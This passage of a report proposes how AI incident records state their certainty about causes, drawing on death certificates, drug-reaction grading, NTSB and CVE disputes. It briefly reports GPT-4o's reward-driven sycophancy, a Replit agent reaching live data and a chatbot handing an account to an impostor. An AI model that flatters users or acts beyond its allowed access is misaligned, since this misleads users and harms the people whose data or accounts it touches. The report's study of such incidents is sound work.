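Drug safety has a more demanding system. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, an assessor has to judge whether the medicine was responsible. Many use a scale from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish foundation that works with WHO on drug safety. It sets out what an assessor needs for each grade:

| Grade | Timing | Other explanations | What happened when the patient stopped the drug |
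|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs cannot explain the event | The patient responded as expected. The event is also a recognised drug effect or a specific, objective disorder, and it returned on a second exposure if the assessor needed that test |
| Probable | Reasonable | Disease and other drugs are unlikely explanations | The patient's response was clinically reasonable |
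| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation | No requirement |

Two more grades cover cases an assessor cannot place. "Conditional" means more data is needed or on its way, and "unassessable" means the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can add to it. The two grades correspond roughly to "pending" and "undetermined".

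Stopping a drug and giving it again is a form of replay, but doctors often avoid the second step because it could hurt the patient. An engineer with a working copy of an AI system can repeat a failure many times without harming anyone, so it is reasonable to require evidence from replay for the highest grade of certainty in an incident record.

Assessors can disagree even when they use the same written criteria. The Brazilian preprint *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* describes three health professionals who independently used the WHO-UMC scale on 90 suspected reactions in 64 hospital patients. They agreed only slightly more than by chance. The scale's criteria use words such as "plausible", "reasonable" and "unlikely", which leave a lot to the assessor's judgment.

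For *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), two physicians and four pharmacists independently graded 63 suspected reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. They often disagreed. Agreement between raters ranged from 38% to 63%, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40. To fix this, the paper replaced the overall judgement with a list of questions, each worth a set number of points. People who record AI failures should likewise prefer grades based on requirements that a second person can check with a yes or no, such as "somebody reran the system without the suspected cause".

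According to UMC's *Clinical assessment* page, the WHO-UMC scale is for single case reports. To judge whether a drug causes a reaction in general, UMC looks at a series of cases and applies the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. Likewise, an AI incident record should state how certain the cause of one event is, and the shared entry for a fault should hold the evidence that the fault causes failures in general.

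### Terms and evidence for an AI incident record

The following definitions combine the death certificate's vocabulary with the drug scale's requirement for evidence:

| Term | Meaning | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | A test or a direct record shows that this cause produced the failure | The failure occurs with the suspected cause and not without it, or reliable logs show the cause at work | The Therac-25 at Tyler gave an overdose when the operator edited an entry quickly, and not when she edited it slowly |
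| Probable | Evidence from this incident favours one cause over the alternatives | The timing fits, at least one piece of evidence comes from the incident itself, and the certifier lists the main alternatives and why each is less likely | Replit's agent could reach live data because the company had not separated its databases |
| Presumed | The case for this cause rests mainly on similar incidents | The certifier links to a comparable incident with a better-supported cause, and no known fact contradicts the comparison | A software error caused the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton |
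| Undetermined | Somebody investigated, and the evidence does not favour any one cause enough to name it | The record names the investigator, the evidence examined and the causes considered | The origin of Claude Mythos 5's bias towards continuing |
| Pending | The investigation is still open | The record names the person responsible and gives a date for the next entry | Anthropic's fourth incident, which it had not yet studied in depth in September 2026 |
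| Not asked | Nobody has investigated this question, or no source mentions an investigation | The certifier lists the sources checked | Press reports on a hijacked account don't mention whether the identity check was working |

When a system fails only some of the time, a suspected cause can be recorded as "established" only if the failure rates with and without it differ by more than chance would explain.

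Under these definitions, Anthropic's "not established" becomes "undetermined". The Replit entry becomes "not asked" unless the editor finds an account of somebody checking the logs, because the agent's own explanation doesn't count as an investigation.

Death certifiers and coders make little distinction between "probable" and "presumed", but the difference matters for software because one fault can exist in many copies. A presumed cause depends on another record. If the cause of the later accident at Yakima had turned out to be mechanical, the Hamilton entry would have lost most of its support. Linking the two records lets an editor who changes one find the other. GMF's "potential" label covers both probable and presumed causes, so its users have to read the annotator's reasoning to tell them apart.

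The table leaves out "possible" because almost any cause that nobody has ruled out is possible. The Brazilian assessors put 52% of the reactions in that grade. A certifier who has several possible causes and thinks none is the most likely can list them all under "undetermined" instead of putting one in the cause field.

Each line of the causal chain needs its own certainty term, because doubt accumulates along the chain. Suppose a record has four lines, and each of the three links between them is 70% likely to be right if the links above it are right. Each link is "probable", but the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or about 34%. A single "probable" for the whole record would overstate the evidence for the underlying cause, which is usually the cause counted in statistics.

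### Whether AI was involved, and what went wrong

A record also needs separate certainty terms for whether the AI system was involved and for which fault occurred. Similarly, a certifier who writes "undetermined natural causes" on a death certificate is confident that the death was natural but doesn't know which disease caused it.

In the case of the hijacked account, the chatbot's involvement is established because it clearly handed the account over, but the fault may still be undetermined. In other cases, the fault is clearer than the involvement. Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites nonexistent court cases and refuses to say how they wrote it. Language models are known to invent citations, so an editor might be fairly sure what went wrong if the lawyer used one. But the editor doesn't know whether the lawyer did, so the record should mark the involvement as "presumed".

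If a record has only one confidence field, readers can easily confuse certainty that an AI system was involved with certainty that the system had a fault. A journalist might take "confirmed AI incident" to mean a confirmed defect, and a company might cite an undetermined fault as evidence that its system was not involved.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection that records some of this uncertainty. It contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates.

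Every record must have a source that the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation as evidence of the event. The researchers keep another 52 leads that failed this test in a separate file and exclude them from the statistics. A quotation makes a record easy to check, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it proves only that a source made the claim.

The registry has a field for the AI system's causal role. In 380 records the system acted, in 69 it was the target of an attack, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in two a researcher only elicited a response. The curator, who made or settled all the labels, flagged the role as debatable in 113 records. The flag marks doubt about how the AI was involved, not the strength of the evidence for a particular fault.

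When a source doesn't mention something, the registry enters "unknown" instead of "no". The sources for 390 of the 487 records (80%) don't reveal whether a safeguard worked. If the registry had left those fields blank, a careless reader could have concluded that the agents in those records had no working safeguard. But "unknown" combines questions that nobody asked with questions that somebody investigated without publishing an answer. The terms "not asked" and "undetermined" would separate the two where the sources allow it.

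The debatable flag lets a reader test how much the doubtful records affect a result. Kumar and colleagues counted the agent-acted records that involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. A researcher's demonstration on a live product does not count unless it affected someone. They classify EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, as demonstrated only, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

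| Treatment of the contested records | Records with realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the curator's labels | 124 of 380 | 33% |
| Leave the contested records out | 100 of 315 | 32% |
| Reassign them to make the share as low as possible | | 27% |
| Reassign them to make the share as high as possible | | 42% |

The first two rows suggest that leaving out the contested records makes little difference. The curator had labelled 65 of the 113 contested records as agent-acted, and 24 of those 65 (37%) involved realised harm, which is close to the share among the uncontested records.

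The last two rows show how far the figure could move if the curator had mislabelled contested records. To get the lowest share, Kumar and colleagues move the 24 contested records with realised harm out of the agent-acted group and move the contested records without harm into it from the other groups. To get the highest, they do the opposite. Mistakes are unlikely to all shift the share the same way, so the true share in this collection is probably nearer 33% than either extreme. But comparing 33% with 32% would make the figure seem more certain than it is, because leaving out the contested records does not test what happens if their labels are wrong.

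If the curator had resolved each doubtful case and discarded the doubt, as coders do with "probably", only the 33% would remain. An outsider would have to go back to hundreds of sources to calculate the range from 27% to 42%.

Even the wider range applies only to these records and does not estimate how often agents cause harm, because the registry contains only failures that somebody made public, and many of those are researchers' reports of weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. The choice of sources can affect the result as much as the doubtful labels. Among the 336 agent-acted records that involve generative AI, the share with realised harm is 24%, but it rises to 40% excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records.

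A second person reviewed every record but could see the curator's labels, so there is no independent measure of how well the two agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in how the incidents are portrayed.

### When "undetermined" is too easy

An investigator who can write "undetermined" may stop looking too soon, and a company that fears a lawsuit may prefer that label to naming its own mistake. The *Natural causes* trial of physicians can't show how often the label would be misused in these ways, because a vague cause was the correct answer for the patient in that trial.

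The harm from leaving out "undetermined" is better documented. Almost half of the New York residents had written a cause they did not believe, and false entries are hard to find later because they look like true ones. An unjustified "undetermined" at least shows the next investigator that the question is open, so it is better to offer the term and make it harder to misuse.

The simplest check is to make "undetermined" take as much work as naming a cause. A certifier who has to list the evidence examined, the causes considered and the reason for rejecting each one saves no time by choosing "undetermined". The list also helps later readers. The Yakima hospital recorded "cause unknown" for its patient's burns partly because AECL's letter had ruled out a malfunction. If the hospital had written "machine malfunction: rejected on the manufacturer's word", anyone who heard about the fault at Tyler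 would have known the reason no longer held.

The certifier should also state why the evidence was insufficient. Conflicting test results, logs the company never kept and logs it refuses to release all leave the cause undetermined, but they reflect very differently on the company. A company also gains less by losing a log if the record always states that the log is missing.

Serious incidents need a second investigator. Swain and colleagues advise referring unexplained deaths to the medical examiner, who may find what the treating physician missed. AI has no equivalent official, but a regulator could require an independent evaluator to review any "undetermined" entry for a death or serious injury before the company closes the case.

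For less serious incidents, a follow-up question may be enough. NCHS advises vital statistics offices to query physicians whose certificates leave the underlying cause in doubt, and to make each question specific and quick to answer. "Did anyone rerun the system with the old identity check?" is more likely to produce a useful reply than "Please provide more detail." The office should keep the question with the answer. In one of NCHS's examples, a physician replies by naming a cancer that was not on the original certificate, but the coder cannot use the reply because nobody recorded the question.

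A regulator could also publish each company's share of "undetermined" entries, much as New York's health department showed hospitals how their heart disease figures compared with the city's. A company with a much higher share than its competitors may be investigating poorly, or it may run systems that are harder to test, so the regulator would have reason to read a sample of its records. Setting a maximum share would be a mistake, because investigators who reached the limit would have to start guessing again.

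## Revising a record when new evidence conflicts with it

Certainty terms let an investigator file a cause early without overstating it. Some of those causes will turn out to be wrong, so a record keeper who receives new evidence has to work out how much of the entry to change. This takes six steps:

1. Decide whether the evidence adds to the entry, refines it or contradicts it.
2. Check who produced the evidence and whether it is independent of what is already on file.
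3. Compare how well each rival cause explains the evidence.
4. Keep, downgrade, replace or withdraw the entry.
5. Write a dated amendment that gives the reason.
6. Correct linked records and published counts.

For the chatbot that gave an impostor a customer's account, the entry might read "probable: the model accepted a story it should have rejected". It might also list two alternatives, that the identity check had stopped working or that an engineer had given the chatbot more authority than the design called for.

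### Sorting and checking the evidence

A bank statement showing that the thief also took money adds to the entry, because it describes the harm without changing the recorded cause. A transcript in which the impostor claims to have lost her phone refines the entry, because it shows which story the model accepted. A log with no sign that the identity check ran that night contradicts the entry, because a working check would normally have left a trace.

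The same bank statement would contradict the recorded cause if it showed a withdrawal from before the impostor first talked to the chatbot, so dates are worth checking even in evidence that looks like an extra detail.

Atherton and McGregor tell the AI Incident Database's editors that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did but written to protect it from blame. They think the strongest records often combine such documents with independent journalism.

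The AI Incident Database files a company's own account of an incident as an "incident response". *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* describes a response as typically covering what happened, why, and what the company has done about it. One example comes from Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a California shopping centre in 2016. The passage quoted from Knightscope's response mentions 25,000 miles of driving without a reported incident and nearly 30 sensors on each robot. Those figures suggest that collisions are rare, but they don't help explain this one.

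Sources that repeat one another count as one piece of evidence. For example, five news stories that quote the same company statement give the record keeper only the company's account.

### Comparing the rival causes

Suppose the record keeper gives the three causes probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% before the logs arrive. The logs contain no entry from the identity check that night. If the check was working and the model was fooled, only a logging fault would explain the gap, so the chance of a missing entry is 10%. If the check was broken, the chance is 60%, since some broken checks still write to the log. If the chatbot had the authority to skip the check, the chance is 30%.

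It helps to imagine 1,000 thefts of this kind:

| Cause | Share before the logs | Thefts out of 1,000 | Chance of a missing entry | Thefts with a missing entry | Updated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model accepted the story | 60% | 600 | 10% | 60 | 24% |
| B: the identity check was broken | 25% | 250 | 60% | 150 | 59% |
| C: the chatbot had too much authority | 15% | 150 | 30% | 45 | 18% |
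| Total | 100% | 1,000 | | 255 | 101%, from rounding |

Only the 255 thefts with a missing entry resemble the real one, and the check was broken in 150 of them. This is Bayes' rule, which can also be written as a formula:

updated share = (earlier share × chance of the evidence under that cause) ÷ (the sum of the same product for every cause)

For B, that is 0.25 × 0.60 ÷ 0.255, or about 0.59. The record therefore changes from "probable A" to "probable B". Calling B "established" would take a test, such as repairing the check and finding that the same conversation no longer lets the impostor in.

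The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three causes is true. If the theft needed both a gullible model and a broken check, that combination should have its own row. "Something else" should also have a row if the record keeper takes that possibility seriously.

Counting the same evidence twice seriously distorts the probabilities in a record. If the record keeper updates after reading about the missing entry in the logs, then updates again after reading a news story based on those logs, the probability of B rises to 82%, even though the story added no new evidence.

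### When words are better than numbers

A company with good records can measure these inputs. The starting shares might come from 40 earlier thefts with similar conversations, of which engineers traced 24 to the model, 10 to the identity check and 6 to excess authority. The other figures might come from replay, in which engineers run a copy of the system 50 times with each fault in place and find the log entry missing in 5, 30 and 15 runs respectively.

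Even these figures are rough, because five missing entries in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. At 21%, B still leads, but only by 47% to 39%. The result also depends on the starting shares. Someone who began with A at 80%, and split the rest between B and C in the same proportion, would end with A at 45% and B at 42%, and should enter "undetermined".

An editor who works from news stories has no counts from which to calculate a percentage, so "probable" is more honest than a figure such as 59%. The figure would look like a measurement, and readers might compare it with 55% in another entry as if the difference meant something.

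The arithmetic can still guide the editor's judgement. A was at first 2.4 times as likely as B (60% against 25%), so B becomes more likely than A if the missing log entry is more than 2.4 times as likely with a broken check as with a working one. An editor can often judge whether it is with some confidence, even if they couldn't defend either percentage. The record should then give the reason in words: "A missing log entry is much more likely if the check was broken." A company that has measured the figures can keep them in its notes, with the number of cases and runs behind each.

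### Choosing what to do with the entry

The comparison leads to one of four actions:

| Result | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The stated cause still meets the requirements for its certainty term | Keep it | The log entry is missing because logging failed across the whole company that night |
| The stated cause no longer meets them, and no rival does | Downgrade it | The logs are missing, and the transcript fits A and B equally well |
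| A rival now meets them | Replace it | The identity check in the worked example |
| The event did not happen, or would have happened in much the same way without AI | Withdraw the record | A supposed deepfake turns out to be a genuine recording |

The record also needs a note when a reviewer keeps the original cause despite the new evidence. Without one, the next person to find the missing log entry will think nobody has considered it.

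A replacement cause must meet the same requirements as any other "probable" cause, including some evidence from the incident itself. If engineers prove that the model was never fooled, that alone does not make B, the next cause on the list, "probable".

### Writing the amendment and correcting the rest

An amendment for the hijacked account could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 March |
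| Earlier cause | Probable: the model accepted a story it should have rejected |
| New cause | Probable: the identity check had stopped working |
| New evidence | Company logs, received 10 March, with no entry from the check that night |
| Reason | A missing entry is much more likely if the check was broken |
| Remaining doubt | Nobody has replayed the conversation with the check repaired |
| Certifier | Name of the person who made the change |

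The earlier entry should stay readable below the new one, because people may already have quoted it and the reason for the change could turn out to be wrong. If the cause was changed because a log entry was missing, and a logging outage later explains the gap, the next record keeper will want to return to the earlier cause and will need to know what supported it. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against hindsight bias and ask them to separate what people knew at each stage.

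The record keeper then follows the links to any "presumed" causes that are based on this record, and to incidents involving other chatbots that use the same identity check.

Published counts change too. If the company's annual table showed 25 thefts from model faults and 10 from broken identity checks, the corrected figures are 24 and 11. The publisher should date the correction, explain it and keep the old table available, so that anyone who cited 25 can see why the number changed. Atherton and McGregor describe a similar problem in their own database, where merging two names for one company can change its incident count without any new incident. They advise researchers to record the date they used the data.

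### The AI Incident Database's update rules

The October 2026 version of Atherton and McGregor's guide covers parts of this procedure. Editors attach a new source to an existing record if it contributes important facts, a primary document, a formal response or a substantially different perspective. They change the description only if the new information alters "the essential event, harm, or AI mechanism", so that the description doesn't become a running news digest. They can describe a later investigation, correction or reversal in the editor's note field, but these notes are always optional. Editors should correct errors openly and should not change which event a record covers without leaving a note.

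Later reporting sometimes undermines a record's central claim, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged. Editors then stop adding sources or revise the record to show the doubt. They should not keep a confident statement about AI just because an earlier source made it. If the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement, they may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

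These rules are clearer about whether AI was involved than about what went wrong. The core fields cannot record confidence in the cause. The optional GMF labels can, but Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that annotators had applied them to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

Suppose an incident database includes a hijacked account. The first news story attributes the hijacking to a chatbot that was easily tricked, and the company later attributes it to its identity check. An editor could reasonably rewrite the description because the reported cause has changed, but without a note about the change, anyone who quoted the old description will appear to have misquoted it. If the editor leaves the description alone, readers can't tell whether the editor rejected the company's explanation or never saw it. An editor who doubts both explanations can add "reportedly", but searching for that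 word won't find every record whose cause became less certain.

An editor's reason for changing a record is lost unless somebody writes it down. The database publishes snapshots, so a researcher can compare two versions of a record, but the comparison shows only that the words changed. There is still a good case for keeping notes optional, because a prominent incident can attract dozens of sources, and writing a note for each would take time that editors could spend on new incidents.

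A narrower rule would add little work, because editors would have to write a note only when the stated cause or its certainty changes. The database would also need one more core field to record certainty about the cause, with "not asked" as a possible starting value.

Removing a record loses the most information. Someone who follows an old citation finds nothing, and someone who comes across the original story may submit it again. The guide's rule on reversed reporting does not require editors to leave anything in the record's place. A short entry with the date and reason for the withdrawal would solve both problems. The database already does something similar for duplicates, whose old numbers redirect to the surviving record.

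### Successive entries for GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company published two explanations within a few days, and a record keeper could have revised the entry after each.

OpenAI started releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

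OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, briefly explained that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

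| Part of the record | 28 April | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The behaviour appears after the update, and OpenAI starts to undo it | OpenAI restores the old version and gives its first explanation | OpenAI gives its second explanation |
| Line a: the update | Probable | Established | Established |
| Line b: what in the update was responsible | Pending | Pending. OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback | Probable: several training changes together weakened the main reward signal. Undetermined: how much each contributed |
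| Contributing factors | Not asked | Not asked | OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and launched although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off |

Line a is marked "established" because restoring the old version served as a rough replay. The behaviour appeared with the update and subsided when the update was removed. But OpenAI removed every change at once, so this test could not show which changes contributed to the behaviour.

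Line b stays "pending" on 29 April because the first explanation came with no evidence that an outsider could weigh against other causes. The second explanation is more specific but less certain. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". An editor who had marked the first explanation "established" would now have to add detail to the entry and lower its degree of certainty.

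Even "probable" may be too strong for the claim that the changes caused the problem in combination. OpenAI suspected a combination because each change had looked beneficial by itself. But it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so one change could have caused the problem alone without anyone noticing. Retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, would help show whether one change was responsible, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

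The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account deserves more weight because it describes the training and review process. But both accounts come from the same company, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Ezell and colleagues cite the case as one whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

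### How other records handle disagreement

The certifier normally decides whether to amend a death certificate. Relatives can prompt a change, as some did in New Mexico. But the cause-of-death section has no field for a disagreement, so if the certifier rejects a family's objection, readers of the certificate won't learn about it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, publishes a "probable cause" for an accident and accepts petitions to change it. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Petitions for reconsideration or modification of report*, only a party to the investigation or someone else with a direct interest may petition. Petitioners must either present new evidence and explain why it was not available before, or show that the findings are wrong. The board won't consider arguments already made, and other parties have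 90 days to comment.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) never officially closes an investigation, according to an article on JD Supra by the law firm Fox Rothschild. In 2015, the board received a petition about the 1959 plane crash that killed the singer Buddy Holly. But if the board refuses a petition, the petitioner cannot appeal to the courts.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list can publicly record unresolved disagreements about its entries. Organisations called numbering authorities, many of them software suppliers, write the entries. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), they should correct seriously wrong information. They can also reject a published entry, for instance because no vulnerability exists, or mark it "disputed". They must explain either decision, and members of the programme must show the disputed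 mark and its explanation wherever they display the entry. An authority that can't yet determine a cause may publish an entry without one, but must add the cause once it has enough information.

The CVE Program's dispute policy (2022) lets anyone dispute an entry and asks them to send written reasons, ideally with evidence, to the numbering authority. Either side may appeal to higher bodies. The disputed mark is meant for cases where a reporter and a supplier disagree and neither can prove their claim, or where the authority refuses to act on a valid objection.

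| Record | Who can seek a change | Who decides | If the evidence can't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death certificate | The certifier, sometimes prompted by relatives or test results | The certifier | The cause or manner may be "undetermined" |
| NTSB report | A party to the investigation or someone with a direct interest | The board, by vote | The cause "could not be determined" |
| CVE entry | Anyone | The numbering authority, then higher bodies on appeal | The entry stays, marked "disputed" |

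CVE disputes are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by the CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counts them for three years:

| Year in the label | Records | Still marked "disputed" | Rejected after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

Fewer than one record in 200 was disputed in any of these years. Beardsley suggests that most entries may be sound, or that disputing one may be too much trouble. About 87% of the disputed records from 2025 were kept, but only 56% of those from 2024, so a disputed mark alone is weak evidence that an entry is wrong.

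Beardsley had to work through the list's file history to get these figures, because a CVE record doesn't show its own earlier versions. According to ManKier's *cve-reject*, a manual page for a tool that manages CVE records, rejecting a published record removes its earlier data and leaves a stated reason. A reader can then learn why the authority withdrew a claim but not what the claim was. An AI incident record should keep both the withdrawn claim and the reason for withdrawing it.

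### A plane crash with two explanations

In November 2018, a Cessna CitationJet rolled to the left soon after takeoff from an airport in Indiana and crashed, killing all three people on board. The jet had extended wings made by Tamarack Aerospace, with small surfaces that move automatically to relieve the extra load. In November 2021, the NTSB gave the probable cause as "asymmetric deployment of the left-wing load alleviation system for undetermined reasons", which led to an upset that the pilot couldn't recover from.

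Tamarack petitioned two months later. AIN's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause for Citation Accident* (2024) reports that the board partly agreed. The new probable cause is the pilot's inability to regain control after "a left roll that began for reasons that could not be determined".

Neither side had proved its case. Marks on the left wing's mechanism fitted several positions, so they could not show whether the surface was fully extended at impact, as the board had concluded, or partly extended, as Tamarack argued. Some pins in the control unit were bent, which could have happened in the crash, as Tamarack claimed, or earlier, during manufacture or maintenance. Tamarack also argued that its system could not have made the autopilot disconnect because the plane had rolled too slowly. The plane had no flight data recorder, and the board found its own estimates of the roll too rough to settle the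 point. Evidence that is about equally likely under two causes does not change their shares.

The 2021 report had already left the reason for the deployment undetermined, and the revision moved the unknown part of the causal chain one link closer to the crash. This is often the right way to downgrade an AI record too, because it removes only the link that has lost its support and keeps the links that both sides accept.

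The board changed the rest of the report to match. It deleted a statement about five earlier unexpected rolls in planes with the same system. The statement was accurate, but a loose screw had caused one of the rolls, in the UK, and the board did not want to imply that the Indiana plane had the same problem. Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aviation Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXXVII* reports that the coded finding changed from a control surface malfunction to "undetermined". The copy at GA Crash Analysis' *Loss of Control in Flight* opens with a notice that the report was modified on 23 February 2024.

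Some readers still misunderstood the downgrade. Flying's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause of 2018 Citation Crash* told them under its headline that investigators had determined the winglets "were not a factor". The board had found only that the evidence was not sufficient to show that Tamarack's system caused the roll.

### When the developer and an outside investigator disagree

Suppose the developer of the chatbot's model blames the identity check, which another company ran. An outside investigator blames the model, after fooling it with the same story in 12 of 40 attempts. The developer replies that the investigator tested a newer version. The version used on the night of the theft and the logs from the identity check are both gone.

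The investigator has shown that the story can fool a similar model, and the developer has a fair point about the version. With no evidence that favours either cause, the record keeper should not choose the more trustworthy party and write "probable". An honest entry could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Line a | Established: the chatbot gave the impostor access to the account |
| Line b | Undetermined: the model accepted a false story, or the identity check was not working |
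| For the model as the cause | The same story fooled a newer version in 12 of 40 attempts |
| For the identity check as the cause | The developer's statement. Nobody has produced a log |
| Disputed | Yes, by the developer, with a link to its response |
| What would settle it | The identity check's logs, or a copy of the original model |
| What this entry does not show | It clears neither the model nor the identity check |

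The last row is meant to prevent misreadings like the one that followed the Tamarack decision. Both companies can see from the row above it what to look for, and readers can see that the evidence is missing and who should have had it.

"Disputed" has its own field because it means that someone objects to the entry, whereas "undetermined" means that the evidence isn't enough to choose between causes. If every objection turned "probable" into "undetermined", a company could weaken any entry by denying it. An objection should change the certainty term only if it changes how the causes compare, either by adding evidence or by showing a mistake in the reasoning. Otherwise the record keeper can link to the objection and leave the cause as it is.

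According to ThreatDown (2023), an unknown person registered a fault in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, as a vulnerability. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, objected that it was not a security problem and wanted the vulnerability programme to reject the entry, but the programme marked it "disputed". On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg asked whether we would also have to call it disputed if someone says the earth is flat. His objection is reasonable, because a permanent "disputed" mark can make a weak claim look as well supported as the case against it. A record keeper who has compared the evidence and found almost nothing to support a claim should withdraw it, and leave the reason and the original wording where people can find them.

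Engineers don't have to wait for a cause to be recorded before they act. AOPA, a US pilots' association, reports that aviation regulators grounded all 91 Citations with Tamarack's system in May 2019, more than two years before the NTSB named any cause. The regulators relied on preliminary findings from Indiana and reports of other rolls. The companies behind the chatbot could likewise repair the identity check and retrain the model immediately, since either might be at fault. But Tamarack filed for bankruptcy protection before the NTSB's first report appeared, so early suspicion can be costly for a company whose product may not have caused the accident. Regulators who act before the cause is settled should therefore make clear that it is still uncertain.

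Downgrading a cause also reopens the question of whether the hazard remains. *Aviation Lessons Unlearned*, by a former NTSB investigator, objects that after the board withdrew its explanation, whatever made the plane roll might still be present in other aircraft. Whatever caused the chatbot's failure could also still be present. When a record keeper changes "probable" to "undetermined", the amendment should name who will look for the cause next, starting with any other incidents that involve the same model or identity check.

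## Making sure records get updated

An amendment can name the person who will look for the cause next, but that person may forget, change jobs or have no reason to reopen the file. Only 2.9% of the New York residents had ever amended a certificate. Updates are more likely if new evidence goes straight to the office that keeps the record, or if someone other than the certifier checks old entries.

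### Updates that don't depend on the certifier

In Bavaria, completed autopsy reports go routinely to the State Office for Statistics. If the findings differ from the recorded cause of death, the office may revise it, according to *Place and cause of death among people with chronic neurological diseases*. The physician who signed the death certificate doesn't have to do anything.

But few deaths produce an autopsy report to send. The study covers 2,536 people with chronic neurological diseases who died in Munich between 2020 and 2023, and only 61 of them (2.4%) had an autopsy. Of the 61 autopsies, 51 were forensic and mainly aimed to rule out external causes such as a fall. On 370 death certificates (14.7%), no underlying cause was given. A company could likewise send every replay result automatically to its incident records, but this would achieve little if its engineers rarely ran replays.

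A US death certificate marked "pending investigation" prompts an update in a different way, because it shows that the cause is still missing. In a suspected overdose, the certifier is often waiting for toxicology results. A registrar can list every certificate that is still pending, but not those that are complete and wrong. The CDC accounts for pending certificates in its provisional overdose statistics. It waits about four months before publishing a month's deaths, shows the share still pending beside each state's count, and gives a second, predicted count that adjusts for incomplete data.

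Neither method helps when a certifier had the evidence all along and misjudged it. In May 2025, Maryland's attorney general published an audit of deaths in custody that the state medical examiner's office had investigated between 2003 and 2019. Twelve forensic pathologists from outside the office reviewed 87 deaths that followed restraint, with three of them judging each case separately. In 36 cases, all three called the death a homicide although the office had not. In five more, two of the three did. ("Homicide" on a death certificate means that another person's actions led to the death, not that anyone committed a crime.)

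The 41 cases are 47% of the sample, but this isn't the office's overall error rate because the auditors chose deaths that were likely to be contentious. The audit shows that outsiders can reach a different answer years later from much the same files. The auditors' opinions alone did not change any certificate, so an audit also needs someone with the authority to act on it.

### EU deadlines for high-risk systems

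Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The article sets deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days for the first report. If that report is incomplete, a complete one must follow, but the article sets no deadline for it.

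Suppose a company tells the authorities on day ten that a user's mistake caused a death, and its engineers find a software fault in month three. The first report had no gaps, so the provision for completing reports doesn't clearly apply to correcting it. If the company had written "probable" and listed what it still had to check, the report would have been visibly incomplete.

The article also requires the provider to investigate without delay. Until the provider has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an AI model, this should mean keeping a working copy of the version that failed.

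The start date of these duties is less clear. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so the delay may not apply to it, and its original start date was 2 August 2026.

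The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 73 may therefore already be in force but apply to few systems. A company that sells such a system should get legal advice rather than assume it has until 2027.

The guidance also appears to be unfinished. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November.

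### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

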